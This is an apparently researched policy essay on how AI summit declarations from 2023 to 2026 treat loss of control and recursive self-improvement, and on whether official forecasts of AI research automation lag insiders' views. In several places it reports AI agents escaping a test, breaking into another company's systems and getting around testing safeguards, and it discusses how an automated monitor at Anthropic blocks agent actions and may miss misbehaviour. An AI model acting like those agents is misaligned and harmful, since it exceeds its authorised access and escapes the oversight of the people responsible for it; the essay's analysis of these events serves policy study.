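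The ministers' text covers adaptation but not self-improvement, which was part of the red line that Yao, Bengio and others had proposed in Beijing two months earlier. A system can adapt to a new computer without becoming more capable, so the text leaves out the part of the red line that matters most for takeoff speed.

AI companies used the same vocabulary in Seoul, where they signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Ministers also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, which the UK government described as a first. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

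### From safety to action and impact

The summits' names show the change of emphasis. The AI Safety Summit of 2023 became the AI Seoul Summit, then the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The change began in Seoul, where leaders treated innovation and inclusivity as priorities alongside safety.

The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, uses none of the six terms in the table below. Its priorities include wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. The signatories praised the safety work done at Bletchley and Seoul but did not mention the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

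The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, for different reasons (Business Standard, 2025). US Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The UK government wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. Within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the institute continued to test whether models could copy themselves or do AI research. In June 2025, the US government also removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

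The hosts' priorities and the much larger number of governments that had to agree are a better explanation than new evidence for why control language faded. Weeks before the Paris summit, Bengio warned in the International AI Safety Report that progress might accelerate. The next edition, published two weeks before the New Delhi summit, included AI research automation in its executive summary. Both times, the summit text moved in the opposite direction from the report.

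According to Fortune (2026), 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the nonbinding New Delhi declaration. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, also lists the UK among the adopters. The count had reached 89 countries and the EU by the time Global Government Forum published *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The declaration's seven pillars cover subjects such as access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills, and secure and trusted systems.

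The preamble to the AI Impact Summit declaration, reprinted by NewsX (2026), calls the advent of AI "an inflection point in the trajectory of technological evolution". The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated before the summit, already contained the words "inflection point". Negotiators probably kept them because a government could sign the sentence whatever it believed about AI progress. To most readers, the words suggest that change is about to speed up, but on an S-shaped growth curve the inflection point is where growth starts to slow.

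Signing also cost little. Even the United States did so, in the same month that a White House adviser rejected global governance of AI.

### The call of September 2026

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on companies to pace the frontier, meaning to deliberately slow the improvement of the best models. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Martin also mentions a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and argues that these events brought recursive self-improvement into mainstream debate.

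About a week later, on 21 September, a group of governments published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories wrote that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They cited recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems, and warnings from "leading scientists and executives" that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

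The call has three main demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

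The last demand revives the thresholds of the Seoul summit, but the signatories left out much of what the executives had said. Martin describes the executives as wanting a slowdown because AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human oversight. The signatories repeat the executives' worry about pace, but they omit this reason for it and do not ask anyone to slow down.

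The original list has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because two signatories are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. Some of the six still showed concern. Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI, and French president Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls at the United Nations the day after the call came out, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

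### The vocabulary compared

In the table, "no" means a text neither uses the term nor describes the idea. The New Delhi row shows whether any of the declaration's seven pillars covers the subject.

| Text | Frontier AI | Loss of control | AGI | Superintelligence | AI research automation | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Footnotes only | Footnotes only | Yes, in plain words | As "self-improvement" |
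| UK annex on future risks, 25 October 2023 | Yes | As "loss of human control" | Yes | Yes | Partly: a system that might run its own training | As "self-improvement" |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1–2 November 2023 | Yes | As "issues of control" | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul texts, 21–22 May 2024 | Yes | As "evade human oversight" | No | No | No | No, but "replication and adaptation" |
| Paris statement, 10–11 February 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
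| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Not a pillar | Not a pillar | Not a pillar | Not a pillar | Not a pillar | Not a pillar |
| Call for control, 21 September 2026 | Yes | As "human direction, oversight and control" | No | No | No | No |

The texts with the most signatories contain the least about control. Fewer than 30 parties agreed to each of the Bletchley and Seoul texts and the September call, compared with 60 in Paris and about 90 in New Delhi.

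### Should the call have named self-improvement?

Two leaders of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wanted governments to go further. Aguirre, its president, asked every country to stop developing the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". A few days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), welcomed the September call as a first step. But he wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers knew how to make it safe. He noted that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged the same. Brakel also wanted more investment in ways to verify how companies and countries use AI hardware, so that a deal between the United States and China could be enforced.

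The omission matters because the leaders called for testing only before deployment, which is too late for a model already doing research inside a company. They could have asked for tests before a company uses a model for its own AI research.

The term "recursive self-improvement" might not have helped much. Brakel wrote of limiting companies' "use" of it, as if they were already using it, but under AISI's narrow definition they are not. The leaders would have had to choose between that definition and a broader one, and some might have refused to sign the result. They could still add the subject later by making a certain level of research automation one of the thresholds that trigger a mandatory meeting of states.

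### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

On 14 September, the Monday after Amodei's essay, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). At the UN eight days later, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre recounts. But on 4 October he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

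Trump then partly reversed his position. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Trump became more willing to talk about danger, but his opposition to strong rules hardly changed. He put superintelligence in the title of a government body less than three weeks after calling the most common fear about it a hoax. He announced the task force shortly after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies and a month before the midterm elections. Either the meeting or the elections could have influenced his tone. None of these remarks was a forecast of how fast AI would improve.

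### Did beliefs change as well?

Control language returned in September 2026, in a call devoted to the problem of controlling AI. Of the 20 countries behind the call, 16 had also signed the Paris statement 19 months earlier, which ignored the problem, so a change in signatories does not fully explain the new wording. Some of these countries, including Germany and Canada, had new leaders by then, and a group without the United States or China could agree on stronger wording more easily.

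"Frontier" probably came from the companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, three months before the UK used the word in its summit papers. The word also seems to have suited governments, because it limited the discussion to a few companies' most advanced products. "Pacing" seems to have come from the companies too, and it spread faster. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders. "Pacing" is also easier to accept than "pause", because it does not commit anyone to stopping.

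New evidence probably did more to bring back "control". In 2023, the UK discussion paper described catastrophic loss of control as a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk. Three years later, leaders could point to agents that had escaped from a test and broken into another company. They had no comparable evidence of self-improvement. Companies were warning about it, but only after the call did METR publish its finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

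Some officials were concerned about speed well before the call. The UK annex of October 2023 warned that if risky capabilities developed quickly, "mitigations could be outpaced", which is very close to what the leaders wrote in September 2026. The annex was marked "not a statement of government policy", whereas prime ministers and presidents put their names to the 2026 warning.

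## Do official assessments lag behind or overstate insiders' views?

Official projections of what AI can do have lagged behind actual progress, by at least ten months for long software tasks. It is much less clear that officials underestimate how much automated research would speed up AI progress, because hardly any official body has estimated this and insiders disagree. Officials and insiders now describe the danger of losing control of AI in similar terms.

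### What insiders have said

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

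The signatories gave no date for automation and called the size of any acceleration hard to predict, making their joint text about as cautious as the International AI Safety Report. Their personal comments are bolder. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, wrote of "the coming intelligence explosion". Leo Gao of OpenAI compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, supported the request but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. The joint text probably lost detail because more than a thousand people had to be willing to sign it, just as a text by 40 UN panellists loses detail because they all have to agree on it.

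Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses internal data up to May 2026. Favaro and Clark write that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Of the three futures they describe, they think a stall in progress is unlikely and AI designing its own successors is plausible. In the third, which they say the evidence suggests is likely, AI does most of the work of AI development while people still choose the direction and judge the results.

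OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The researcher would still work under human supervision, so reaching the target would not be recursive self-improvement in AISI's sense. OpenAI itself defined the intern and measured its success.

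### What the company figures measure

| Figure | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research work (August 2026) | Work in which people only supervise at a high level | Claude did the rating |
| Anthropic's engineers merge 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 (spring 2026) | Lines of code | Quantity, not quality |
| Anthropic's research staff produce 4 times as much with AI (March 2026) | Median guess of 130 employees | People overestimate how much AI helps them |
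| Claude makes a small training program run 52 times faster (April 2026) | Performance on one fixed task | The result depends on how inefficient the original program was |
| OpenAI's agents work 3.1 days for every day of human work (August 2026) | Running time of agents | An agent's day may achieve more or less than a person's |

The 26% figure, which Chan and colleagues quote, comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how the company calculated it. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI.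 About 26% of the work reached the second-highest level, at which AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. None of it reached the highest level, at which AI works without any human involvement.

The share was under 1% in February, but AI's contribution did not necessarily grow 26-fold in half a year, because the measure counts only work above a threshold. If AI was already doing 70% of a typical task and the threshold was 80%, a modest improvement could move many tasks past the threshold at once. By August, more than 90% of Anthropic's research work already involved at least collaboration between people and AI. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the company's models improve, since the quarter of the work that AI leads might be the easiest.

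In a summary of their paper, Chan and colleagues write that OpenAI reported systems "routinely completing" research tasks that would take staff days. OpenAI more carefully described well-defined tasks under human direction, "including" some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also disclosed that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A minister who read only the summary would probably think the systems were more independent than OpenAI had claimed.

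Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) estimated that the increase implies researchers would be 2.3 to 2.7 times as productive, even if AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. The true gain could be smaller if AI writes needlessly long code, or if staff now produce a lot of code that is barely worth having.

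### A dated test of the official projections

In late 2025, AI completed 30-minute software tasks 80% of the time. The International AI Safety Report started from that figure and assumed that the task length would double every seven months. At that rate, AI would complete tasks of about 1 hour 40 minutes by December 2026 and, after four doublings, tasks that fill an eight-hour working day in April 2028.

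No measurement from late 2026 at the same success rate appears to be public. The last update listed in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is from May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, METR found that this model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, but at a 50% success rate. METR's tasks are too short to measure anything longer reliably.

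The fairest available test is therefore to apply the seven-month doubling time at a 50% success rate, where METR has measurements and finds a very similar trend. The table shows when the time horizon should have reached longer tasks, starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. It also includes the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath.

| Milestone | Expected date | What happened | Difference |
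|---|---|---|---|
| 8-hour software tasks, 50% success | August 2026 | 12 hours in February 2026 | At least 6 months early |
| 16-hour software tasks, 50% success | March 2027 | At least 16 hours by May 2026 | At least 10 months early |
| 8-hour software tasks, 80% success | April 2028 | No public measurement | Unknown |
| Score of 75% on FrontierMath | 2030 | 88% by July 2026 | At least 3½ years early |

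METR changed its set of tasks in early 2026, so the older and newer figures are not perfectly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A 16-hour horizon in May 2026 would fit a seven-month doubling time only if GPT-5's horizon had been about 6.6 hours, nearly three times the published figure.

The official projection was probably too slow at an 80% success rate as well. It implies tasks of about 50 minutes in May 2026, and the 16-hour horizon at 50% success is more than 19 times as long. In late 2025, the 50% horizon was only about four or five times as long as the 80% horizon, so that ratio would have had to grow about fourfold for the projection to be on schedule.

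Some forecasters noticed the faster trend early. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revised data, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicts that the pace will fall again in 2026 or 2027, once companies are using a large share of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. If that happens, the official projection will become less wrong, but it will still have missed the early gains.

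Results from real work are less impressive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The seven-month trend from GPT-5 would have predicted roughly 50% success on ten-hour tasks by then. On this comparison, AI is behind the official projection.

The two results can both be right. METR times skilled contractors who are new to a project, and says that someone familiar with it would often be faster. A task that takes a newcomer ten hours might take an OpenAI researcher three. METR's tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, which much research lacks. At OpenAI, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

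Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a similar finding. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee. The official projections therefore underestimated how quickly AI would progress on the kind of task they described, but a government that equated those tasks with a researcher's working day would now expect too much of AI.

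### Why official assessments could lag

Reports take months to write and review, and some of the relevant figures change greatly in that time. An official who collected evidence on Anthropic in March 2026 would have found AI leading 1% of the company's research work. By August, when the report might have come out, the share was 26%.

Published research also tends to miss the people who benefit most from AI. The International AI Safety Report cites a METR trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19%. When METR (2026) repeated this kind of trial, programmers held back tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot, because they might have had to do them without it. Some of the keenest users of AI did not take part. METR concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound. A panel that relies on such trials may underestimate AI's effect even if it reads every paper.

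The lack of access to unreleased models matters most for measuring acceleration. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that AI progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its earlier pace. Including Anthropic's internal models makes that conclusion untenable and raises the estimated speed of progress at Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

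A company's public statements can lag behind what it believes. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A minister told "not yet twice as fast" would get a very different impression from one told "nearly twice as fast", even though both phrases can describe the same number.

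Recent AI progress surprised some specialists as well as governments. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has written extensively about automated AI research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who signed the July statement, called the recent pace of progress "a shock" even after three years of testing AI's capabilities. Better access would help officials keep up, but it would not have guaranteed a correct forecast.

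### Why insiders could overstate

AI companies have reason to exaggerate. Investors pay more for a company that seems close to automating research, and ambitious researchers want to work there. A leading company might even gain from a slowdown that made it harder for rivals to catch up.

But Anthropic also has a reason to understate the speed-up, because crossing its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration brings scrutiny. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

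Anthropic's earlier estimates look too cautious. After its staff said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly another tenfold rise in productivity, to about forty times the original level. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research doubted the fourfold gain but guessed that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough to double progress.

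METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which fits Redwood's estimate much better. Nobody claims that AI had made the company's staff 40 times as productive by then. Additional compute explains part of the doubling, so the finding doesn't establish the exact number. But it shows that a company can exaggerate how much AI helps each employee and still underestimate the effect on the company as a whole.

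Selection bias is a stronger reason for caution. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to join an AI company, and a petition records only the views of those who agree with it. If 30% of a company's 5,000 staff expected an intelligence explosion, a statement could attract 1,500 sincere signatures even though most of the staff disagreed. The July statement is good evidence that concern extends to the top of several rival companies, but not that most of their employees share it.

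Staff surveys have similar problems. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a survey of how employees used AI provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier studies had shown that people judge their own productivity badly. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

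Research ability is also hard to infer from task scores. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude had to suggest the next step at 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A judge, also a copy of Claude, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Together, the results show that AI can help researchers avoid some mistakes but is far from replacing their judgement, although the first result alone could suggest that AI has better research judgement than people.

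In another experiment, Claude-based agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring system, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. An automated laboratory could produce many results like this without improving its next model much.

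Some well-informed people expect full automation much later than the companies do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, so even a government that trusted only his forecast would have good reason to prepare. Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance to a less extreme outcome, the automation of AI research, by the end of 2028.

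### Timing

Officials have lagged in judging when new AI abilities would arrive, and insiders have been more accurate. This conclusion rests mainly on software tasks and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and it may not hold for work that is harder to grade.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures and thinks that AI could nearly reach full automation by the end of 2027, about 12 years before Erdil's median. His extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the first, but OpenAI's agents still spend only a minimal share of their tokens on high-level planning. Official bodies have mostly avoided giving a date. Their assessments would be more useful if they included this range and explained which assumptions account for the difference.

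### The size of the speed-up

METR's main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

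When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic's rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Until someone finds out which explanation is right, governments shouldn't assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

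None of these figures shows what would happen after full automation. Official bodies probably haven't lagged behind insiders on this question, because insiders don't know the answer either. Pachocki, Clark and other insiders wrote with academics about an intelligence explosion and described the evidence as preliminary and "sometimes mixed". Officials who call dramatic acceleration plausible but uncertain hold a similar view.

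### Control

Some officials worried early about losing control of AI. The UK government described loss of control in 2023, before companies published detailed figures on how far AI was automating their research. By September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries were demanding human control of AI, and OpenAI had admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

Insiders know far more than officials about how well oversight works in practice. Of more than a billion actions that Anthropic's agents took in August, an automatic monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. A second system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and only the 50 or so most serious reach a person. The low block rate could mean that the agents seldom misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot. Officials would need access to the underlying records to tell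 which.

Governments also lag behind the July signatories on what to do about the speed of AI development. The signatories wanted tools for pacing it across the whole industry, but the leaders who issued the September call asked for neither a slowdown nor the means to carry one out.

OpenAI's experience shows why such tools would be hard to design. In August, the company restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons, and the model's share of the chips in the affected workloads fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the decline. A government that restricted only the most dangerous model might slow work on that model while leaving total AI research almost unchanged.
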